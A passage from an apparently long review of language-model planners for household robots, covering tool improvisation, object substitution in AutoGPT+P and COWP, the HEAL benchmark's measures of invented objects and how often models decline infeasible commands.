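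The models also differed in how readily they judged a problem unsolvable. Tian and colleagues compared several of them with people on a sample of 323 problems. If 22% of the sample was unsolvable, as in the full collection, GPT-4 correctly explained why for about one in ten of the unsolvable problems, individual people for a little under half, and Claude 2 for about three quarters. But Claude 2 misjudged whether a problem was solvable in 26.7% of all its answers, mostly by rejecting problems that had a solution. Overall, GPT-4 was right 62.4% of the time and Claude 2 52.7%, while people scored 65.1%.

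GPT-4's rate of infeasible answers fell by 9.7 percentage points when Tian and colleagues prompted it to check whether each step was physically possible and revise its answer. The same prompt did not help Claude 2 or Llama 2. Llama 2 always labelled its first answer as wrong and changed it blindly. Tian and colleagues tested the prompt only on solvable problems, so it is unclear whether a self-check would help a model recognise unsolvable ones.

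These models are old, but newer ones still have trouble with the physical details. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including some from the GPT-5 family, 14,000 tasks that require using an everyday object for an unusual purpose. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often picked a plausible object, but their performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the property that makes it work. A robot needs this information to know which end of the key to hold. Performance soon stopped improving with model size, and the fairly small Qwen3-32B was better than the GPT-5 models at finding new uses for tools.

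Qian and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini on 100 of the MacGyver problems. They told it to list the parts and physical properties of each tool before answering. Its average feasibility score, as judged by GPT-5.2, rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5.

Models also struggle with a picture version of the test, built by many of the same researchers, in which they see a scene and can ask for close-ups of objects and their parts. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* that even the strongest models got less than 25% right. Some answers relied on properties that the images did not show, and in others the model settled on an object too early. Training on examples of careful inspection, paired with examples of these mistakes, more than doubled the score in the best case. In both the text and picture versions, the researchers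 started from an object that works and wrote a task around it, so a planner trained on such tasks might become better at finding tools without becoming better at declining.

### Whether the robot should try

The argument for improvising is simple. Without a tool, RoboTool's robots could not have done any of the six tasks, and with one they succeeded 77% of the time in the real world. Whether that is good enough depends on what a failure costs. If a workaround succeeds with probability *p*, it is better on average than doing nothing when

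*p* × benefit of success > (1 − *p*) × cost of failure

At a 77% success rate, trying is worthwhile only if a failure does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a success does good. Failing to drag a milk carton closer may waste a minute or spill some milk. A robot that falls between two sofas might break something far more valuable than the crossing. In an ordinary home, where nobody has measured the objects, *p* would probably also be lower.

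Some checks limit the harm from a wrong guess. Skreta and colleagues simulate each movement before the real robot performs it, and replan if it fails in simulation. They still had to add safety terms to the motion software, because it often produced movements that would have been unsafe in a laboratory. ToolAnalogy's lifting test helps in a similar way, by revealing that a crowbar is too heavy before the robot swings it.

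But testing a method in a simulator doesn't show whether the user would accept it. Akbulut and colleagues gave Spot an IKEA coffee table as one possible platform. Their method takes into account the table's height and whether it fits between the obstacles, but the owner may not want a robot standing on it. Tian and colleagues addressed acceptability by telling the people who checked their problems to count one as solvable only if it had a safe and reasonable solution. Their example of an unsolvable problem is reheating takeaway food when the only source of heat is a car engine. The engine is hot enough, but the instructions rule it out as unsafe. GPT-4 gave a less careful solution to another problem, which was to save space in a suitcase by cutting up the comforter.

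Yeke and colleagues are stricter still and count workarounds as errors when the planner should have abstained. That seems too strict for the kettle, which most people would expect a robot to move without asking. For the coffee table, the robot could ask first. RoboTool's Planner already writes out which object the robot will use and why before the robot moves, so a system could show the user that explanation and wait for an answer.

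## AutoGPT+P: replacing a missing object on purpose

AutoGPT+P, the planner that Birr and colleagues built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, chooses a replacement for a missing object by comparing what the two objects can be used for. Its affordances are these uses, such as drinking or cutting, whereas SayCan's are estimates of whether a skill will succeed. Neither of the two numbers that SayCan multiplies measures whether a lemonade would suit a user who asked for a cola.

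Robots chose substitutes before they had language models. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022), a survey, describes programs that compared the shape or material of the available objects with those of the missing one, and others that searched networks of stored facts. *What Stands-in for a Missing Tool?* (2018) gives the example of serving food on a plate when there is no tray. In *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019), a program chose a substitute for each of 11 missing tools from five random objects, and human experts made similar choices in all 11 cases. But the program had information on only those 11 kinds of object, from data a robot had gathered with its sensors. AutoGPT+P gets its information about objects from ChatGPT, so adding a new kind of object takes only a few more questions.

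### Four tools and a loop

The robot runs an object detector on its camera image, then looks up each detected object in a stored table of affordances for each kind of object. To make the table, Birr and colleagues gave ChatGPT 40 affordances with short definitions, such as "The object is designed to drink from" for "drink", and asked which ones applied. With the best set of questions, GPT-4 produced a table for 70 kinds of object in which 87% of the entries were right, and it found 91% of the affordances that people had assigned.

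The language model receives a text summary of the robot's memory, which includes the objects, the known locations and any replacements already found. It then picks one of four tools:

1. **Plan.** The model writes a formal goal for a symbolic planner. If the goal contradicts itself, for instance by putting an apple in the robot's hand and in the bin at once, a checking program returns an error message and the model tries again.
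2. **Partial Plan.** This works in the same way, but the prompt allows a goal that covers only part of the command.
3. **Suggest Alternative.** This names an object in the scene that could replace a missing one.
4. **Explore.** The robot goes to a place it has not yet looked at and adds what it detects there to its memory.

The model keeps picking tools until the Plan tool produces a complete plan. If it picks no tool, the system treats the run as a failure, even when nothing in the house could replace the missing object.

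The Suggest Alternative tool is only for objects the user asked for. When a command doesn't specify which object to use, the symbolic planner chooses one. A request to chop a cucumber doesn't mention a knife, so the planner can use any object that affords cutting.

### Finding a replacement for a glass

Suppose the user asks for a glass of milk, and the robot sees a coffee cup, a water bottle, a bowl, a milk carton and a box of screws. The affordance names in this table are from AutoGPT+P, but their assignments to objects are made up for the example.

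| Object | Affordances |
|---|---|
| glass (missing) | grasp, contain, liquid-contain, drink, pour |
| coffee cup | grasp, contain, liquid-contain, drink, pour, heat-resistance |
| water bottle | grasp, contain, liquid-contain, drink, pour, enclosed-contain |
| bowl | grasp, contain, liquid-contain, heat-resistance |
| milk carton | grasp, contain, liquid-contain, pour, enclosed-contain |
| box of screws | grasp, contain |

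The algorithm has five steps:

1. It looks up the affordances of a glass.
2. It asks the language model which of them matter for this task. For a glass of milk, the answer might be "liquid-contain" and "drink".
3. It removes every object that lacks one of these two. The coffee cup and the water bottle remain.
4. It finds the rarest relevant affordance in the scene. Four objects can hold liquid but only two are for drinking from, so it picks "drink".
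5. It asks the language model which remaining object is most similar to a glass as something to drink from. The model should choose the cup.

Birr and colleagues assume that the rarest affordance is the most relevant. This rule is rough but sensible. Almost everything in a kitchen can be grasped, so knowing that an object can be grasped barely helps in judging whether it can replace a glass.

The third step follows the prose of the paper. The printed algorithm has a different condition. If A(o) is the set of affordances of object *o*, and R is the set that matters for the task, the two versions are:

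- prose: keep *o* if R ⊆ A(o)
- printed algorithm: keep *o* if A(o) ⊆ A(glass)

The printed condition keeps an object only if a glass can do everything the object can do. It would remove the coffee cup because it is heat-resistant, the water bottle because it has a lid, and also the bowl and the carton. Only the box of screws would remain, because a glass, like the box, can be grasped and can hold things. The condition also ignores R, which makes the second step nearly pointless. The printed condition is almost certainly a mistake, and the paper's prose describes what the researchers meant.

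### How often it chose well

Birr and colleagues tested the Suggest Alternative tool on 30 scenarios at each of three scene sizes. Each scenario had a list of allowed replacements, and the tool succeeded if it named one of them. For comparison, the researchers asked the language model directly which object in the scene would best replace the missing one.

| Objects in the scene | GPT-4, simply asked | GPT-4, with the algorithm | GPT-3.5, simply asked | GPT-3.5, with the algorithm |
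|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

GPT-4's gain of 0.13 in the larger scenes is four scenarios out of 30, which could be partly luck. GPT-3.5's gain is much clearer, from 10 scenarios to 24 in the largest scenes. The algorithm seems to help mainly by shortening the list of objects the model has to compare. A stronger model probably needs this help less, so the gain might be even smaller with the models of 2026.

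The researchers then ran the whole system on 150 simulated scenarios. With GPT-4 it succeeded in 79% of them.

| Group of 30 scenarios | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Plan | 87% |
| Partial Plan | 83% |
| Explore | 77% |
| Suggest Alternative | 77% |
| Combined | 70% |

Only the last two groups were built around substitution, and they use the same 30 tasks, so the paper's description of all 150 as tasks with missing objects is slightly too broad. The Plan group comes from an earlier test in which the planner knew every object from the start. In the Combined group, the robot also has to explore, because it starts out knowing only one location.

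A program simulated each plan's actions and counted the run as a success if they reached a goal state that the researchers had written in advance. No user judged the outcome, so the score measures agreement with the researchers about which replacements are acceptable.

Most failures in the Suggest Alternative group came from invalid replacements. In the Combined group, the system most often failed by planning before it had found all the objects or their replacements. In the Partial Plan group, the researchers wanted the system to do what it could and leave the rest. It succeeded with the fewest necessary tools in only 13% of these scenarios, because it often also called Suggest Alternative to look for a replacement or chose Partial Plan repeatedly.

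The team also gave 20 requests to two humanoid robots, and the system planned 15 of them successfully. For "Give me a glass", it chose a coffee cup. For "I want a glass of water", it found neither a glass nor water, so it replaced the glass with the coffee cup and the water with milk. The requests "I want to drink water" and "I am thirsty" led to the same plan. Milk is a good response to "I am thirsty", but someone who asks for water may well not want milk. For "I want a cup of water", the system got stuck trying to replace the cup, even though it was on the table.

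It is unclear whether users had any say in these choices. In the published logs, the plan follows the substitution without a question in between. An illustration in a later summary by Birr and colleagues shows the robot asking, "Can I use a cup instead of a glass?" But none of the four tools lets the system ask the user a question and wait for the answer, so it can announce a substitution but can't act on a refusal. The researchers list letting the user change or stop a plan as future work.

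### When nothing in the room will do

If no object passes the filter, or if the language model picks an object that the filter removed, AutoGPT+P ignores the affordances and asks the model for the best replacement. The researchers define the substitution tool as a function from a task and a missing object to an object in the scene, so it cannot return "none". In a room with only a sponge and a box of screws, AutoGPT+P may offer the box to a user who wants a glass.

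The test could not reveal this problem because every scenario had at least one allowed replacement. Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, expect no plan when a needed object is missing, so they would mark even the cup as an error.

The fallback compensates for gaps in the affordance table, which contains about 91% of the entries it should. If a task needs two affordances and the errors are independent, a suitable object will have both listed only about 83% of the time (0.91 × 0.91). Without the fallback, the filter would wrongly remove roughly one suitable object in six, and some of those errors would become false refusals. A safer fallback would first ask the model whether any object in the room would do, and only then ask which.

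### Asking a person to act

AutoGPT+P does better when the object is there but the robot can't perform the action. The symbolic planner treats people as agents with their own abilities, and each action has a cost that depends on who performs it. In an example from Birr and colleagues, the cost is 1 for the robot and 1,000 for a person. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost.

If the robot can't open the milk carton, the plan with the lowest score has the person open it (1,000) and the robot grasp it (1) and pour (1), for a total of 1,002. If the robot could open the carton, the total would be 3. When the robot can do a job alone, it would ask for help only if working alone took about a thousand steps, and the researchers tested no plan longer than 20. In practice, then, the robot asks only when it can't do the job alone. The score for a person's action could be set lower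 for someone who would happily open a carton to get the milk sooner.

The planner treats each ability as something the robot either has or lacks. A robot that can open cartons but usually spills the contents will therefore open a carton without asking for help. The costs also apply only to physical actions. The planner can ask a person to open the milk, but it cannot ask whether there is a clean glass upstairs.

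### Asking about each object in turn

*Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called COWP. It starts with a symbolic planner whose rules describe the normal way to do a task, and uses GPT-3 to extend those rules when something goes wrong. Unlike AutoGPT+P, it has no table of affordances.

If the robot is about to fill a cup with water and detects that the cup is broken, COWP prompts GPT-3 to judge whether filling it is still suitable. If the answer is no, the system adds a rule against filling broken cups and plans again. If the planner finds no plan, COWP prompts GPT-3 about the other objects in the room, with questions such as "Is it suitable for a robot to fill a bowl with water?", and adds a rule for each yes. When several objects pass, COWP uses a third prompt to have GPT-3 choose the most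 suitable one for the task in this situation.

The second question's advantage over AutoGPT+P's fallback is that the model can answer no for every object, in which case COWP reports "no solution". The wording also matters, as performance fell when the researchers replaced "suitable" with "possible", probably because people could drink from many things that they would not want to drink from.

Ding and colleagues showed 112 people the steps of 12 kitchen and dining tasks and asked what problems might occur. They kept 1,085 of the answers, including a missing glass, a dirty cup and a power cut. In each simulated run, the robot had half of a collection of 86 objects and a 10% chance of meeting a problem at each step.

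| Planner | Tasks completed | Problems handled |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt, which writes plans as program code | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Inner Monologue | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Symbolic planner with a fixed store of extra facts | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Symbolic planner alone | 44.3% | 0% |

The second column is more informative because many runs had no problems, so the symbolic planner alone completed 44.3% of the tasks without handling any.

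COWP handled only 36.9% of the problems, but many of them, such as a locked kitchen door or a tap with no water, had no solution that the robot could reach. It did best at setting the table, where it handled around 70% of the problems, many of which involved missing tableware. "No solution" is the right answer when a robot fails to wash a glass during a power cut, but the researchers seem to have counted only solved problems as handled. They also don't report how often COWP gave up when it shouldn't have.

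Six engineering students judged the plans. A successful plan had to use actions that the robot could perform and that people would find acceptable. Drinking water from a pan, for example, counted as a failure. This tests substitution better than a fixed list would, because the judges could reject a choice that nobody had foreseen. Inner Monologue sometimes planned to serve water in a bucket when there was a clean glass in the room. But the students were between 20 and 40 and may not share the standards of an older person with a care robot.

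In a demonstration with a real robot, the cup held a knife, a fork and a spoon, so the robot put a bowl on the dining table instead and explained that the cup was occupied. Explaining the substitution is more open than making it silently, but the user heard about the bowl only after it had arrived. Many people would also have preferred the cup with the cutlery taken out.

### What an object's class leaves out

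COWP can account for a dirty cup because its questions mention the object's condition. AutoGPT+P looks up the word "cup", so it assigns the same affordances to clean, dirty and cracked cups. The affordance table also doesn't account for who the user is. It defines "drinkable" as something that "can be safely drunk by a human", which is true of milk in general but not for someone with a milk allergy. None of the 40 affordances covers ownership either, so AutoGPT+P doesn't distinguish a flatmate's favourite mug from any other replacement.

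The table has a single heat-resistance entry for both ceramic cups and thin plastic ones, which differ in how much heat they tolerate. Even a ceramic cup is a bad choice if it is still hot from the microwave.

Agrawal, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents*, split the choice of a substitute into three questions: whether the object has the right function, whether it suits the particular task, and whether it is in a fit state to use. A candle, for example, has the function of giving off heat but doesn't suit the task of heating soup. The researchers turned these questions into multiple-choice tests, using people's answers as the standard.

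Google's PaLM, the strongest model on most of the tests, chose the option with the right function 98.6% of the time with two options and 92.7% with five. When all the options had the right function but only one suited the task, it scored 90% with two options and 65% with five. It did worst on the third question, picking the best of five suitable objects in usable but imperfect condition only 32.4% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. It was better at avoiding unusable objects, choosing the unusable one 4.2% of the time when there was one among the five.

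Newer models would surely score higher, but the order of difficulty is still a problem for AutoGPT+P. Its filter checks an object's function, which language models already knew well. AutoGPT+P checks suitability only with a short question at the end, and it has no information about the object's state. The multiple-choice tests always included a right answer, so they also don't cover a room with no suitable substitute, such as the one with only a box of screws.

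Size is another property of the individual object. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a test of robots controlled by language models, many models tried to move a large television onto the shelf when asked to put everything there.

*What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (Siva, 2026) describes A4D, a method that estimates an object's affordances (what it is good for) from its image instead of its class. A4D also measures how uncertain each estimate is, and looks for new affordances when the known ones don't fit. This could help a robot notice that a crushed cup no longer holds water, but it would not help with allergies or ownership, which an image doesn't show.

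*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE, a system that starts from the user's need. GPT-5 scores each instruction and each tool on the same 19 affordance dimensions, and a tool fits an instruction if their scores are close. For "I am thirsty", a robot might bring a cup, a bottle of water or, if there is no bottle, a bowl. AIDE planned more than 80% of 400 test cases correctly. But a vague request makes substitution easier, because the user hasn't asked for any particular object. Someone who asks for a bottle of water may want to take it on a walk, and a bowl wouldn't work for that.

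### How people react to the wrong drink

None of these experiments measured what users thought of a substitute they had received. The closest evidence predates language-model planners. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, showed 317 people a short video of a robot and an illustrated story. In the story, Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a Coke, and in most versions it brings back a Sprite. Chris says, "OK, good. But I wanted a Coke."

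The robot then replies in one of four ways. It says only "OK", apologises, offers the drink for free, or gives Chris options, such as sending it back to look for a Coke. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 from Chris's point of view.

| Version of the story | Satisfaction | Would use the robot again |
|---|---|---|
| Right drink | 4.64 | 4.61 |
| Wrong drink, "OK" | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrong drink, apology | 2.46 | 3.06 |
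| Wrong drink, free | 2.68 | 2.99 |
| Wrong drink, options | 2.36 | 3.12 |

The wrong drink cut satisfaction by more than half, and nothing the robot said afterwards came close to restoring it. The free drink helped satisfaction most. Offering options made participants most willing to use the robot again, but those who cared most about efficiency tended to dislike it, possibly because it gave them more work.

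In some versions the robot warned at the start, "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." People who saw the warning rated the robot as more competent (3.27 against 3.03) and more trustworthy (3.01 against 2.73). Satisfaction rose only from 2.33 to 2.52, which could be chance.

The study has limits as evidence about substitution. Participants read about a drink but did not receive one. The robot also picked the wrong can by mistake, even though there was a Coke on the counter. People would probably judge a robot more kindly if it said there was no Coke and offered a Sprite, because it would have done nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues did not test a robot that asks before it fetches the drink. Their results suggest that the robot should mention the problem early, because an explanation on delivery, like the one COWP's robot gave with the bowl, may come too late to help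 much.

Asking every time would be tedious, though. Suppose one person in twenty would refuse a cup in place of a glass, and fetching something else takes two minutes. Bringing the cup without asking then wastes six seconds on average, about as long as the question would take, so the robot can reasonably bring the cup and mention the change. With milk in place of water, the harm to one user with an allergy outweighs any time saved, so the robot should ask first. It should also ask when the user has named a brand or a particular person's mug, because that wording suggests another one may not do.

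## HEAL: removing the needed objects and seeing what planners do

Birr and colleagues included at least one acceptable replacement in every scenario of their substitution test, so they could not observe what a planner does when the scene offers nothing suitable. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this case in HEAL. They took household commands a robot could normally carry out, changed the command or the scene so that the two no longer matched, and recorded which objects 12 language models put into their plans.

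### Four ways to create a mismatch

Li, Zhao and colleagues had already collected 438 commands for two simulated households in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024). Of these, 338 came from VirtualHome, the simulator used in the early GPT-3 experiments, and 100 from a second simulator, BEHAVIOR. For each command, the model receives a list of the objects in the scene and their states, and returns node goals and edge goals. VirtualHome commands often leave out steps and objects, as "write an email" does. BEHAVIOR commands mostly specify where to put objects, such as a modem under a table.

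Chakraborty and colleagues changed these prompts in four ways, which gave them 2,574 test prompts.

| Change | Example | Prompts | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add distractors to the command | The basket of clothes is now "past the microwave", but there is no microwave | 438 | The original goals |
| Remove a needed object from the scene | A laundry command with no washing machine on the list | 1,260 | No plan |
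| Rename the objects in the scene | "Soap" becomes "detergent" | 438 | The original goals |
| Replace the whole scene | A laundry command in a scene with a table and a plate | 438 | No plan |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the distractors and the synonyms. The researchers chose at random which of the objects in the benchmark's reference goals to remove.

The renaming test concerns a milder problem than the others. If the list has a "pail" and the model writes "bucket", it has picked the right object but used the wrong name. The researchers still count this as a hallucination, because software that looks for "bucket" on the list will not find it.

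### Two ways to count invented objects

HEAL uses two measures that other researchers had developed for image captions. CHAIR is the share of the objects in a model's output that do not exist in the scene:

CHAIR = invented objects in the output / all objects in the output

For POPE, the researchers list the objects they know to be absent and ask of each one whether the output mentions it:

POPE = absent objects that the output mentions / absent objects asked about

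Suppose a user wants the clothes in the basket washed with soap, but the researchers have removed both the soap and the washing machine. The planner returns three goals:

- (clothes, inside, washing machine)
- (washing machine, on)
- (basket, next to, washing machine)

One of the three objects mentioned in the goals does not exist, so CHAIR is 33%. POPE covers two absent objects, the washing machine and the soap. Only the washing machine appears in the output, so POPE is 50%. Chakraborty and colleagues saw models make exactly this mistake, inventing the machine and leaving out the soap.

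If the plan also mentioned three more objects that were in the scene, CHAIR would fall to 1/6, or 17%, although the robot would still be looking for a washing machine. POPE would stay at 50%. The researchers added POPE because CHAIR favours long outputs.

They also calculated CHAIR for states. One model, for example, gave some chairs the state "ARRANGED", although the only available states were clean, free, grabbed and occupied. Such errors were fairly rare. In mismatched VirtualHome scenes, 1.4% of the states in GPT-4o's output were invalid.

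### Irrelevant objects and needed ones

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. These are some of the VirtualHome results.

| Model | Released | Object removed: CHAIR | Object removed: POPE | Scene mismatched: CHAIR | Scene mismatched: POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 16.6% | 45.5% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
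| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7.6% | 31.1% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Large | November 2024 | 21.1% | 54.6% | 47.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B (small) | April 2024 | 20.4% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 66.5% |

On the unchanged commands, only 1.0% of the objects in GPT-4o's output and 2.1% of those in Claude's were invented. The figures in the table would therefore have been hard to predict from a benchmark that contained only feasible commands.

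Claude mentioned a distractor, such as a microwave that was in the command but not on the list, only 0.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 3.5% of the time. Both were far more likely to include an absent object when the task depended on it. This fits Chakraborty and colleagues' explanation for the invented objects, which is that models fill in whatever a task seems to require.

The small models did much worse with distractors. Llama 3 8B mentioned 60.5% of them, and Google's Gemma 2 9B mentioned 81.0%. But some of these mentions were harmless. One command was to put books on a shelf without bumping into a printer, which was the distractor. The model added the goal that the robot should not be touching the printer. That counts as a hallucination, but a robot in a room without a printer already meets the goal.

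Claude was slightly more likely to name an absent object when only one was missing than when the whole scene was wrong. A laundry room missing only its washing machine probably gives a model less reason to suspect a problem than a room with only a table and a plate. A single missing object is also closer to what a household robot will encounter, since people will more often ask for a glass when all the glasses are in use than ask for laundry to be done in a dining room.

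The models invented far fewer objects in BEHAVIOR. Claude named a removed object 3.3% of the time and GPT-4o 10.7%. In mismatched scenes, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash named none of the missing objects. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to BEHAVIOR's more explicit commands, which leave the model less to fill in. But GPT-4o's CHAIR in mismatched scenes was still 31.9%, while its POPE was only 9.9%, probably because it often returned an empty list. An empty list lowers POPE but adds no objects to CHAIR, so the few plans GPT-4o did write could dominate the CHAIR figure.

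### Text lists and images

To compare lists with images, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three small vision-language models the VirtualHome distractor prompts with the scene presented as an image, as text, or as both. The figures are POPE scores.

| Model | Image | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

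Every model did better when given both text and images, perhaps because it could check one against the other. The small advantage of text over images might disappear on a real robot. HEAL's text came from the simulator and was accurate, whereas a robot has to generate its own list of objects and will miss some.

The researchers did not repeat this test with needed objects missing, because they would have had to alter the simulated rooms to get matching images. Models handle distractors and needed objects very differently, so these results are weak evidence of whether a picture of a laundry room would stop a planner from inventing a washing machine.

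### Reasoning about an object that is not on the list

Two of the small models, versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1 model, write out their reasoning before they answer. In one mismatched scene, the command is to wash dirty clothes, but the scene has a table, a cupboard and a plate. The Llama version first writes, correctly, that the washing machine "isn't listed, which is a problem". It then writes that the machine may be "implied but not listed", and concludes that it is perhaps part of the scene. The Qwen version writes that the machine must be there because the task involves putting clothes into it.

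Another command is to watch television, but the scene has only coffee-making equipment. The Llama version correctly reasons that it can't put the television in its goals because the television isn't on the list, yet it then includes a switched-on television anyway.

In these cases the model detected the problem and could have declined, but it treated the command as evidence about what the scene contained. That inference has some basis, since people seldom ask for laundry in a home without a washing machine, and a robot's object list can be incomplete. A planner that could search might reasonably look for the machine. HEAL's models could only write goals, so a guess that the machine might exist led to a goal that assumed it did.

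Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how often the models reasoned like this. The reasoning versions did not clearly do worse than the ordinary ones. When an object was removed in VirtualHome, the reasoning version of Qwen named it 39.9% of the time, compared with 47.6% for ordinary Qwen. The reasoning version of Llama named it 38.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for ordinary Llama.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, released as a preview in April 2025, allows a better comparison because the researchers ran it with its "thinking" on and off. These are its POPE scores in VirtualHome.

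| Change | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Synonyms | 7.8% | 20.0% |
| Object removed | 50.9% | 39.0% |
| Scene mismatched | 61.9% | 47.1% |

Thinking made the model better at ignoring irrelevant objects and at using the names on the list, but also more likely to invent an object that the task needed. Perhaps this is because the model works out what the task requires as it reasons, then adds those things to the goals. The effect was smaller in BEHAVIOR, where thinking raised POPE from zero to 5.5% in mismatched scenes but lowered it from 6.2% to 4.8% for removed objects. Newer models may differ, and Yeke and colleagues tested several from 2026.

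### A shower instead of a washing machine

A plan can avoid invented objects and still be useless or dangerous. Chakraborty and colleagues give three examples from the Claude and Gemini models, which did best at avoiding invented objects.

| Command | Objects listed | Goal in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the washing machine | bathroom, shower | The shower is on |
| Pick up the cat and rub a hand on it | washing machine, trousers | The robot is holding the trousers |
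| Wax the dust off the vehicle | bed, door | The bed and the door are not dusty |

Each plan keeps the action from the command but applies it to a different object. A shower can be turned on, but it won't wash the clothes, and it could soak the bathroom or someone in it. Holding a pair of trousers doesn't help a user who wanted the cat stroked. Dusting the bed is harmless, but the user didn't ask for it. A planner that compared what objects are for, as AutoGPT+P does, could have rejected the shower.

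In the cat example, the model first wrote that there was no cat and that the goal "cannot be fulfilled", then said it would pick up the clothes instead. A user who read this would at least know about the change. But if the robot's software passes on only the formal goals, the explanation is lost and the user isn't told about the substitution.

All three plans score zero for invented objects. The first mentions only the shower, which is in the scene, so its CHAIR score is 0/1. POPE measures whether the output mentions a washing machine. It doesn't, so POPE is also 0/1. An empty list would also have a POPE of zero, so neither measure can distinguish a planner that declines from one that turns on the shower.

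The rest of the robot's software might not catch the mistake either. HEAL's models wrote goals that no robot acted on, so the consequences of an error depend on the software that receives the goal. A symbolic planner given the goal (washing machine, on) would find no such object and return no plan. Given (shower, on), it would find a plan, and the robot would turn on the water. Inventing a washing machine is therefore the safer error in a system with such a planner.

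### How often the models declined

Chakraborty and colleagues examined the VirtualHome outputs in which five of the larger models did not invent the missing objects. They counted an output as declining if it was an empty list or an explicit rejection.

| Model | Declined, object removed | Declined, scene mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.04% | 73.71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.68% | 66.44% |
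| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.09% | 43.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.10% | 18.99% |
| Mistral Large | 2.65% | 17.33% |

These percentages leave out the plans with invented objects, so the models declined even less often overall. The published figures for removed objects give approximate counts. Of 582 prompts, Claude named the removed object in 265. It declined 18 of the other 317, or 3.1% of all prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the object in about 48, declined 107 (18.4%), and wrote some other plan for the remaining 427.

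Some of those 427 plans may be sensible partial plans rather than substitutions like the shower. If the soap is missing, a robot can still put the clothes in the washing machine and tell the user that it needs soap. Muriki and colleagues would reward such a plan, but Chakraborty and colleagues count both it and a good substitute as failures.

The removed object was not always essential, either. The researchers took it from the reference goals, and they note that models rarely invented the more peripheral items. A plan without one of these may still do most of what the user wanted.

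Other plans may contain only ordinary mistakes. Chakraborty and colleagues checked the outputs for unchanged commands that contained no invented objects. In these, Gemini 2.0 Flash's goals covered only about half of the reference goals, compared with 60% to 68% for Claude's. A model that often leaves out needed objects when they are present will also leave some out when they are absent. This could partly explain why Gemini scored only 8.3% for inventing removed objects, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between that and Claude's 45.5%.

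The results for mismatched scenes are easier to interpret because none of the needed objects are on the list. A useful partial plan or substitute is therefore unlikely, and returning no plan is almost always right. Among the outputs without invented objects, about a third of Claude's and more than four-fifths of Mistral Large's still contained goals. Most of these were probably bad plans.

The prompt made declining harder. The version that Li and colleagues published for BEHAVIOR tells the model to take object names from the list, so inventing an object broke an explicit instruction. But it also tells the model to output only the goals, in JSON format, without "any notes or explanations". A model that followed these instructions could decline only by returning empty lists. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model to reject commands in words. Asked to pick up a phone when the list had only a stereo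 and a bin, it explained that the phone was not on the list and then gave two empty lists. The explanation broke the output format, but this was the most useful response in the study because it told the user what was missing.

### Telling the model what is missing

Chakraborty and colleagues also asked three small models to revise their first answers, showing them each answer followed by one of two messages. The general message said that the answer was "inconsistent with the scene information" and asked the model to refine it. The specific message made the same request but named the invented objects, for example by stating that the scene did not contain a washing machine. These are the POPE scores in VirtualHome, rounded to whole numbers.

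| Model | Object removed: first answer | General hint | Objects named | Scene mismatched: first answer | General hint | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 31% | 5% | 66% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 43% | 20% | 67% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 41% | 17% | 71% | 55% | 42% |

The general hint helped only a little, because it added no information to the list the models already had. Naming the objects helped much more and nearly eliminated the problem on prompts with distractors, where Llama's POPE fell from 60.5% to zero. But in mismatched scenes, Qwen still mentioned 42% of the missing objects after being told that objects it had invented were not there.

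Chakraborty and colleagues see this as evidence that models cannot recognise an infeasible task. The wording of the messages may also have contributed. Both messages asked the model to refine its answer, and neither mentioned that it could decline. A model that took the request literally would have to write another plan, even though no good plan existed. The researchers do not report how many of the revised answers were empty and how many used an unrelated object.

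An ordinary program, without a language model, can find invented objects in formal goals by comparing the names in the goals with those on the list. It has to do this anyway to write the specific message, and it could then reject the plan instead of asking for another one. But it would accept the shower, because the shower is on the list.

Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou (2026), in *3D-VCD*, try to prevent invented objects while the model is writing. A language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method calculates the scores twice, once with the true scene and once with a distorted version, and combines them:

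final score = (1 + α) × score with true scene − α × score with distorted scene

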